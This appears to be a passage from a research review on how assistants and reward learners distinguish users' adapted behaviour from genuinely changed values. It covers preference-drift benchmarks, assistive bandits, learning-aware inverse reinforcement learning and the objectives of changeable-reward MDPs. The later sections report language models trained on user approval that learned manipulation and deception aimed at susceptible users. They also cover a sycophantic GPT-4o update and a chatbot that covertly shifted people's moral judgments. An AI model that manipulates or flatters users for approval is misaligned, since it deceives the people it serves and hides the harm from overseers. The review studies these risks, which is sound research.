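The models could usually recognize a suitable reply but often didn't write one. When the user's preference was uncertain, 59% of their replies mainly acted on the old preference. Asking the user is one of the simplest ways to test whether values have changed, but the models seldom made it the main part of a reply.

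In *AdaHome*, Lim, Li and Stein (2026) test a smart-home assistant on changing preferences. The assistant stores each action that a user confirms or corrects. When she gives a similar command later, it averages the stored actions, with more weight on recent ones. An action from a week ago counts about half as much as one from today. If she had the light on for three movies a week ago and off for two today, the estimated probability that she wants it on is about 43%.

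AdaHome's developers tested it without real users, on 30 sequences of eight commands that they wrote themselves. The preference stayed the same in some sequences, changed briefly and then changed back in others, and changed for good in the rest. AdaHome followed the stable preferences 87.5% of the time, returned to the old preference after 80% of the brief changes, and adopted the new preference after all of the lasting changes. The corresponding figures for a more standard method, which adds retrieved preferences to the model's instructions, were 52.5%, 10% and 30%.

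AdaHome treats a lasting change in behavior as a change in preference, but behavior that adapts to the assistant can last just as long. Suppose a user stops asking for dim light because the assistant always turns off the heater when it dims the lights. After a few weeks of bright evenings, AdaHome's estimate would shift toward bright light, even though she still prefers dim light.

In HorizonBench, life events change the simulated users' preferences, and the tested models only read finished histories, so the users can't adapt to the models. Dey and colleagues planned the preference changes before the conversations began, and AdaHome's users follow a script. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes a tutoring experiment in which simulated students do react to each thing the tutor says, but according to a preference that the researchers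 assigned, such as wanting direct explanations. The experiment doesn't model students who learn how the tutor responds to feedback and change their replies to steer it.

A model could therefore do well on the changed preferences in these tests by treating every lasting change in behavior as a change in values. A benchmark could expose this error with pairs of simulated users. Both might mention early on that they are vegetarian and later stop mentioning it, one because she has started eating meat and the other because the assistant lectured her about protein each time. Their conversations with the assistant would look alike from then on, but each history would also include a dinner order placed elsewhere, showing whether the user still avoids meat. The test would ask the model to plan a meal for each user.

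## Reward learners that treat the person as still learning

To tell adapted behavior from changed values, an observer has to assume something about how people choose. One proposal is to assume that a person's values stay fixed while her knowledge or skill changes. If she behaves differently in her second month, the reward learner attributes the difference to what she has learned since the first.

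### Helping someone who doesn't yet know what she likes

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, modeled a robot that helps such a person. They started from the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options without knowing how well each pays on average. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

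1. The person asks for an option, based on her experience so far.
2. The robot picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person experiences the result. The robot doesn't see how much she enjoyed it.

The robot's aim is to keep her regret low. Regret is the reward she misses by not getting the best option every time.

If a person knows her tastes and asks for her favorite more often than anything else, a robot can give her whatever she requests most. This can fail when she is still learning. Suppose she enjoys half the cups of her usual tea, and knows it. A new tea would please her 80% of the time, but her first cup of it is bad. If she always asks for the tea with the best record so far, she will go back to her usual one. A robot that follows her most frequent request will keep serving it, and she will never find out that the new tea is better. All her later requests depend on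 the same bad cup, but the robot counts each one as new evidence.

A better robot occasionally serves each tea regardless of what she asks for, but does this less often over time. The new tea's record then climbs toward 80%, she starts asking for it, and the robot starts serving it in response. Chan and colleagues proved that with such a robot, average regret falls to zero for anyone who asks most often for the option with the best record.

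Some people who choose poorly are easy to help. Suppose someone asks for the same tea again after a good cup and switches after a bad one. Without help, she would drink the better tea only 71% of the time, however long she continued, because she abandons it after every bad cup. But the robot can infer from her next request whether she liked the last cup, so it has the same information she has and can use it better. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, her strategy had an average regret of 3.5 with the robot's help, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without help.

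The robot needs a reasonably accurate model of how she learns. The table shows how much it changed a simulated person's total reward over 50 rounds, compared with no help:

| How the person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she usually picks the best so far | Robot assumes she already knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best so far | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a good result, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
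| Picks each option as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Favors options she is unsure about | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

The robot that ignored learning made four of the five people worse off. The assumption in the middle column was safer, since it helped everyone except the near-optimal chooser, who hardly needed help. But modeling the person as a learner doesn't always help. The person who switches after bad results lost 2.21 with a robot trained to expect the near-optimal strategy, more than she lost with the robot that assumed she already knew her tastes. All these people were simulated, so the results don't show which assumption would be safest with real people.

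A music or film service faces a similar problem, because it can record which recommendations a user accepts but not how much she enjoys them. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who learns her tastes from the items she accepts and rejects those that seem clearly worse. The paper proves that the service can find her best option, but that the number of interactions it needs grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the chance of getting it wrong. Reducing that chance from 10% to 1% therefore takes about ten times as many interactions, compared with about twice as many if the service could observe her enjoyment directly. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) extends the model to users who also seek out unfamiliar items.

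### What a change in behavior can reveal

A person who is still learning can reveal more about her values than one who has finished learning. Giles and Chan found this in small simulated examples. One example works like a vending machine with two buttons. The left button usually gives an apple and the right one a banana, but with probability ε the machine swaps them. An observer sees which button a customer presses and which fruit comes out, and wants to know which fruit she prefers.

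Suppose her favorite fruit is worth 1 to her and the other −1, β is 1, and the observer initially considers both preferences equally likely. A customer who knows the machine chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using each button's average value. A new customer starts with an estimate of 0 for both buttons and presses one at random. Her estimate for that button then becomes the value of the fruit she got.

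If she gets an apple and likes apples, she will press the same button again with probability e / (e + 1), or 73%. If she prefers bananas, the probability is 27%. Pressing it again therefore raises the probability that she likes apples from 50% to 73%. The table compares this with a customer who knows the machine and presses the apple button twice:

| Chance of a swap (ε) | Knows the machine, presses "apple" twice | New customer, gets an apple and presses the same button again |
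|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 73% |
| 40% | 69% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% |

When ε is 50%, the buttons make no difference, so a customer who knows this reveals nothing about her taste by her choice. The new customer reveals her taste only because she wrongly thinks the button determined the fruit. To infer her taste, the observer has to know she will make this mistake. If she tried the other button out of curiosity, the observer would wrongly infer that she disliked the apple.

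In another simulation, Giles and Chan designed four reward functions that lead an experienced demonstrator to behave identically, so an observer couldn't tell from her behavior which one she had. But after 500 demonstrations by a learner whose choices were fairly consistent (β = 5), the observer was nearly certain of the right one. In the grid world, the learner was more informative than the experienced demonstrator when choices were noisy (β = 2) and less informative when they were consistent (β = 10).

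The observer needs a model of learning because, for each candidate reward function, it works out what the demonstrator would have learned from the results so far, and then how likely this makes her next action. A wrong model can introduce errors at every step. In the grid world, an observer that assumed an experienced demonstrator was still learning did about as badly as one that assumed a learner was experienced. Smaller errors did less harm. The learners' rule had a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how they estimate the value of an action from later rewards. When its true value was 0.5, observers that assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 raised the probability of the true reward function from 4% to at least 20%.

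Other researchers infer rewards from how software agents change as they learn. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) gives the observer the agent's successive policies, while *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses only the situations the agent encounters and the actions it takes.

### Finding the best action but not the size of its reward

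An observer may know that a person learns well without knowing how she learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Gould and Russell, May 2026) analyzes what her behavior then reveals about her preferences. It calls her a no-regret learner if her total regret after T rounds is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. For example, if f(T) is √T, her total regret is at most 10 after 100 rounds and at most 100 after 10,000, so her average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

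A very simple method finds good actions for her. In each round, the observer predicts that her previous action is the best one. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and measure the observer's error by how much reward someone would lose by acting on each prediction. The first prediction is a guess and costs at most 1. After that, each prediction costs exactly what the copied action cost her, so the total error is at most

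1 + f(T)

With f(T) = √T, the observer loses at most 11 over 100 rounds, or 0.11 per round. The guarantee covers the total, so any single prediction may still be poor.

But she may reveal nothing about how much better the best action is. Suppose she has two options, happens to pick the first on the first day, and never tries the other. The true rewards might be (1, 0) or (1, 0.9). In both cases, she has no regret and leaves the same record. Any estimate of the second reward will be off by at least 0.45 in one of the cases, and watching her longer doesn't help. So no method can guarantee an average error that shrinks toward zero for every no-regret learner. This problem is separate from the general argument that behavior alone can't reveal values, because here the observer already knows that she chooses well.

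The difference matters when her circumstances change. Suppose a price rise makes the first option worth 0.5 less to her. She should keep it if the rewards were (1, 0), but switch if they were (1, 0.9). An assistant that had only copied her choices would have no basis for recommending one over the other.

Knowing how she learns can solve this problem. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that an observer can estimate the gaps between rewards from a single learner's choices. In one of the strategies they studied, the learner tries all the options in turn and drops one when its average reward falls too far behind. In a simplified version, she drops an option once it trails by at least 2/√n after n tries of each. If the rewards are 1 and 0, she drops the second option after 4 tries of each. If they are 1 and 0.9, she needs 400 tries of each.

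This doesn't work for every sensible strategy. A person might try options at random for a fixed period and then stick with the best. She settles on one on the same day whether the gap between the options is large or small, so her actions again show only which option was better. Guo and colleagues also proved that the observer's error can't, in general, shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is how often she tried the worse option. A precise estimate therefore generally requires her to have tried the worse option many times.

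### When averaging works

A reward learner can also recover the sizes of rewards if the person never entirely stops choosing the worse options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider someone who chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β, using her current estimates of the rewards, which may be wrong at first but become more accurate over time. With β = 1, she will eventually pick the first option 73% of the time if the rewards are (1, 0), but only 52% of the time if they are (1, 0.9).

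The observer counts how often she has picked each option, treats these shares as Boltzmann probabilities and solves for the rewards. For example, let the rewards be (1, 0), and suppose that she thinks the options are equally good for the first 100 rounds and then learns the truth. On average, the observer's estimate of the gap changes as follows:

| Rounds observed | Share of first option | Estimated gap |
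|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 200 | 61.6% | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 72.9% | 0.99 |

Her early mistakes stay in the average but make up less and less of it. The theorem covers both situations with many options and tasks in which her actions affect what she faces next. The observer must know β and can recover only differences between rewards. The guarantee starts only after she has tried every option at least once, and it is weaker if she picks some options very rarely.

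The table summarizes what the researchers proved and what they only conjecture:

| What the observer wants to recover | No-regret learner | Learner who converges to Boltzmann choice |
|---|---|---|
| A good action | Possible by copying | Conjectured |
| Her eventual choice probabilities | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The size of the rewards | Impossible in general | Possible by averaging |

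The last column has a proof for the hardest goal and only conjectures for the other two, even though averaging should give some guarantee for all three when there is a single repeated choice. If every estimated reward is within 0.1 of the truth, the option that looks best can be at most 0.2 worse than the best one. The conjectured guarantees are stronger, with a total error that grows roughly with √T and doesn't get worse when she rarely picks an option.

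### Fitting how people learn

All these methods start with an assumed learning rule or a guarantee about how well the person learns. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, instead fitted a learning rule to data. They describe what a person currently believes or wants by a set of numbers, θ, and model how it changes:

next θ = f(first θ, everything she has seen and done so far)

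Here f is a neural network. Nobody can observe θ directly, so the researchers fitted f to people's actions, assuming that each action was close to optimal given θ at that moment. They also simplified the robot's motion and the person's goals enough to calculate her best action with a formula. The robot then uses f to plan actions that will change θ.

They tested this with a robot arm that people steered by pointing a finger at a webcam. Participants had to guide the arm to four goals on a table, but it drifted to one side. Twelve people provided data for fitting f, and ten others took part in the test. Each of the ten did three runs of about a minute with an arm that followed their commands unchanged, and three with an arm that adjusted their commands to teach them about the drift. The teaching arm exaggerated its drift at first so that people would notice it sooner.

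People's commands were significantly closer to optimal with the teaching arm (F(1, 19) = 12.943, p = 0.001), but they didn't notice an improvement in their performance (p = 0.689) or in their understanding of the robot (p = 0.299). People gave these commands while the arm was still adjusting them, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have steered without its help. The study also had no condition in which the arm disturbed commands at random, which would have shown whether the fitted model was necessary.

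Tian and colleagues also used the same method to change a simulated person's goal. She wants to put an object in one of three trays but hasn't noticed that only one has room. A robot whose model allowed her goal to change pushed hard toward the empty tray early on and needed to help less later. A robot that treated her goal as fixed pushed too weakly to persuade her and eventually gave up.

In this simulation, θ stands for the person's goal, so the model represents her change of mind as a change in what she wants. The researchers note that her reward could instead be constant, with only her subgoal changing. Her change of mind could mean that she has learned a fact, if she wants the object in any tray with room, or that she has been overruled, if she cared about a particular tray. The network would fit both cases, because its designers decide in advance whether θ stands for a belief or a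 preference.

### Adaptation that the models leave out

These models cover people who learn about the world, but mostly leave out other kinds of adaptation:

| Model | Does the person react to the system? | Does she act strategically? | Can her values change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Yes, she learns from the options it picks | Not in the main simulations, though the theory allows choices that only send a signal | No |
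| Yao and colleagues | Yes, she learns from the recommendations she accepts | No | No |
| Giles and Chan | No | No | No |
| Guo and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Tian and colleagues | Yes, but she plans as if the robot will do nothing | No | Only in simulations, where the change could also be a new belief |

The exoskeleton method of Park and Collins also keeps values fixed, and lets only the wearer's response to each setting change.

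Leaving out strategic behavior is a serious problem in the streaming app example, where the listener began to withhold likes from a song she still enjoyed. A model that assumes she is still finding out how much she enjoys the song would treat her early likes as a beginner's mistakes. Those early likes were the better evidence, because she had not yet learned what a like does. The longer she withheld likes, the closer the averaging method's estimate would come to −0.41, the value the app inferred without any model of learning.

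A learner could instead model her growing knowledge of the app. In Tian and colleagues' model, θ could stand for what she thinks a like will do, but their simulated person doesn't plan for the app's response, so she would never use that knowledge to steer it. The learner would also have to model the strategic choice that Cen and colleagues describe for music listeners, which none of the models in the table includes.

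A model that assumes fixed values makes a different error about the person who came to love jazz after a year of hearing it in a café. It can explain her new choices only as a discovery, which implies that she would have enjoyed jazz just as much on the first morning if she had known it better. If the café created the taste, this is false, and a recommender based on this model would count the year of jazz as a service to the person she was at the start.

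## What to optimize when values do change

Suppose a café plays jazz for a year and this gives a customer a taste for it. Her reward function has changed, and whether the year was good for her depends on whether it is judged by the old function or the new one. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which reward function a system should optimize then, especially when the system itself caused the change.

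### A reward function that depends on the person's state

Engineers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), which has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the person's possible "cognitive states"
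- A, the system's possible actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward for that step as a person in cognitive state θ would judge it

An action can therefore change both the world and the person's reward function. The definition doesn't specify which θ to use to evaluate each step, so the designer has to add an objective that does.

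In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender can show him one or do nothing. Showing him one makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. His rewards are:

| | Do nothing | Show a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

One natural objective is to add up the rewards as Bob judges them at each moment:

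real-time reward = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Over H steps, doing nothing yields a total reward of 10H. Showing Bob a conspiracy theory every time yields −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, or 100H − 200 in total. Doing nothing is better over two steps (20 versus 0), but influence is better over three (100 versus 30), and its lead keeps growing. From three steps on, the policy with the highest total therefore turns Bob into someone he did not want to become. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximize clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment.

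The result in Bob's example holds more generally. The paper considers settings with two possible reward functions and an irreversible switch between them. It proves that, over a long enough horizon, optimizing real-time reward favors influencing the person whenever they would be more satisfied per step, on average, after the change than they could be without it.

Planning only one step ahead would protect the original Bob, but it would also favor content like clickbait, which earns a high reward now and leaves the user disillusioned later. A system has to plan further ahead to account for that disillusionment.

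### Judging everything by the initial reward

The system could instead judge every step by the reward function Bob had at the start, R_θ₀. It would then leave the original Bob alone. But if it first met him after he had become a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he drifted back to his old self, it would try to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob every month what he wants might not solve the problem, because the influenced Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

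Optimizing the initial reward can also move a person away from the preferences that defined it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that follows his initial reward encourages him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

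The paper compares eight objectives in all:

| Objective | Who judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at that step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores her earlier objections, so influencing Bob pays off even over one step |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Locks in early preferences, and makes Derek miserable |
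| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Can't help her improve on that course, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person as she is, but the system may not alter how she changes | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is, looking one step ahead | Limits what the system can do, and still serves clickbait |
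| Privileged reward | The version of her that the designers consider right | Somebody has to choose that version, and following it can still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could come about | Often allows only inaction |

The last of these permits only policies that every version of the person finds at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the permitted policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. In Bob's case, the only permitted policy is inaction.

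A better formula might not solve this problem. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once nudged, she has energy and wants more nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. An objective that uses only the rewards and the transition rule must give the same answer for both, so the difference must come from a judgment about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

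### What counts as a changed reward

The state θ covers everything in a person that affects how she evaluates an outcome, including her beliefs, emotions and preferences. The paper informally defines her reward function at a given moment as whatever the best available reward-learning method would output if applied to her then. By this definition, the streaming listener's reward for her song fell from 1 to −0.41, although she enjoyed it as much as ever and had only learned what a like does.

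Carroll and colleagues think that a change in beliefs generally shouldn't count as a change in reward, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate the two in practice. The formalism leaves the question open, so it doesn't distinguish adapted behavior from changed values. Someone has to make that distinction before choosing an objective, because the right objective depends on it. If the listener still enjoys a song and is only withholding likes, optimizing her initial reward keeps the song, while optimizing the real-time reward, as the app measures it, drops it. If she has tired of the song, optimizing her initial reward keeps playing it.

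### The costs of the two errors

A system can mistake adapted behavior for new values, or new values for adapted behavior. Suppose the app can't test which has happened and puts the probability that the listener's taste has changed at p. Playing the song is worth 1 to her if her taste is the same and −0.41 if it has changed, and skipping it is worth 0. Playing it is the better bet as long as

(1 − p) · 1 − p · 0.41 > 0

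which holds for p below about 0.71. The app should therefore keep playing the song until it is at least 71% sure that she has gone off it. A learner that takes her press rate at face value in effect sets p to 1.

How much evidence an assistant needs before accepting that a user's values have changed depends on the stakes. If a user has become a vegetarian for moral reasons, one meal with meat may be far worse for her than a missed steak would have been for her old self, so a meal planner should accept the change on weaker evidence. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Obeying may help her break a resolution she still holds, but refusing may overrule her after she has changed her mind.

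The first error is often hard to notice, because once the app drops the song, the listener has no more chances to press "like" and the app gets no new evidence. The second is easier to notice because users complain, but a system that treats new requests as tactics or lapses can treat the complaints the same way, leaving the user no way to tell it that she has changed.

### The user who stops asking

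Suppose a woman asks her meal-planning assistant for her grandmother's fish stew, and the recipe comes out wrong every time. She values a good stew at 4.5 and the effort of each attempt at -1. After n failures, she puts the chance that the next attempt will work at 1/(n + 2). Before the third attempt that chance is 1/4, so the expected value of the stew is 1.125, which outweighs the effort, and she tries again. After the third failure the chance is 1/5 and the expected value is 0.9, so she stops. She still wants the stew as much as before, but because she no longer asks, she won't find out if a later version of the assistant gets it right.

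Her wants may also change because she can't have the stew. The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argued that satisfying people's wants is poor evidence that a society is doing well if they want little because little is available to them. He distinguished this process, which happens without the person noticing, from deliberately training oneself to like what one can get. He also distinguished it from learning through experience, because an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option returns, while a learned one usually lasts.

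Applied to the stew, this suggests asking the woman what she would like, and then fixing the recipe and telling her so:

| What happened to her | Asked whether she would like a good stew | After the assistant can make one |
|---|---|---|
| She gave up asking | Yes | She asks for it |
| Sour grapes | No | She comes to want it again |
| She discovered food she likes better | No | She still doesn't want it |

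In the first case her behavior adapted, while in the second and third her values changed. But it seems wrong to treat the second case like the third. An assistant that accepts the sour-grapes preference benefits from its own failure. Under real-time reward, it even has a reason to prefer users who have given up, because its failures disappear from the record and its average rating rises. The developers would see no demand for fish stew and no reason to fix the assistant.

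Judging by what she would have wanted without the assistant works well in the first two cases, since she would presumably have kept wanting the stew. In the third, it would ignore something she really did discover with the assistant's help. Philosophers also disagree about how much less an adaptive preference should count. If she has accepted living without the stew, she may not want the assistant to keep bringing it up.

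### Training on users' approval

Chatbot developers commonly train their models on people's ratings of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after it has influenced them. Flattery or false authority can then raise a rating as much as being right does.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned manipulative or deceptive tactics. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else, so the problem would be hard to see in average results. Further safety training and filtering by another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were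 simulated, the experiments don't show how easily real people would be manipulated.

A milder version reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. This is the company's own diagnosis, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. It also doesn't establish whether the model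 changed its users, only what the model learned from them.

### Do assistants change what people want?

The most thorough test so far is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to vary how "relationship-seeking" it was, meaning how much it joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the user as a friend might.

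In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the reserved ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell and ratings of the reserved ones rose. People found both about equally helpful. Yet their sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end, people who had used a relationship-seeking version also scored 5.8 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in the future. In a separate group who had only one conversation, the difference a month later was small and not significant.

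Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the AI more while liking it less. People's values may have changed, or they may have learned that a friendly chatbot is good company, since they still found it somewhat more engaging than the reserved one in the last session. The increase in sadness came mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Whether or not their values changed, a company that trained its model on first-session ratings would overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly chatbot a month later. The month of friendly conversation had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health.

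The trial gives clearer evidence about beliefs. People assigned to the friendly versions were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious. The researchers measured this belief only at the end, so they could compare the randomly assigned groups but not track how individuals changed.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 981 people used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for talking about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The researchers randomly assigned the conversation topics. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 points among people told to discuss personal matters and fell by 1.2 points among those given impersonal topics. A general trend toward AI during that month would not explain this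 difference.

Two shorter experiments in the same paper suggest that learning played a large part. After a five-minute chat with an AI about an emotional experience, people thought it much better at giving emotional support than they had expected. Those who had first asked for a human now rated the AI's support about as highly as people who had asked for an AI had expected to before theirs. Someone who wants good support and learns that a chatbot can provide it can change her choice without changing her values.

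Of the people who had talked to an AI, 70.1% would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues present this as a sign that using AI leads people to choose it again. But judging by the group sizes implied by their statistics, about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had asked for an AI beforehand. Most of the gap therefore came from people turning away from AI after talking to a human stranger.

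Only a few studies measure values directly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults filled in a standard values questionnaire three times in one session, each time after writing advice on someone's dilemma. Before writing about the second dilemma, three quarters of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary. Compared with the readers, those who had a conversation shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale toward personal goals such as achievement and away from social ones. By the third questionnaire, the difference was close to zero.

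The conversation seems to have changed which values people had in mind, but not their lasting priorities. If an assistant learned a user's values right after such a conversation and kept optimizing them as her initial reward, it would lock in a shift that might have passed within minutes.

A chatbot that tries to persuade people may have longer-lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. Without the participants' knowledge, the chatbot argued for leniency when their rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts for which the chatbot had urged leniency fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation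 and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot barely changed.

Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people repeat them, and the persuasive chatbot always pushed in that direction. The averages for the neutral chatbot combine high and low ratings, so they could hide this drift, although Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled it out. People may also change their verdict on a manager who promotes his relative because they heard a new argument about the case, not because their view of fairness changed. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so asking people whether a system has changed their minds may not reveal that it has.
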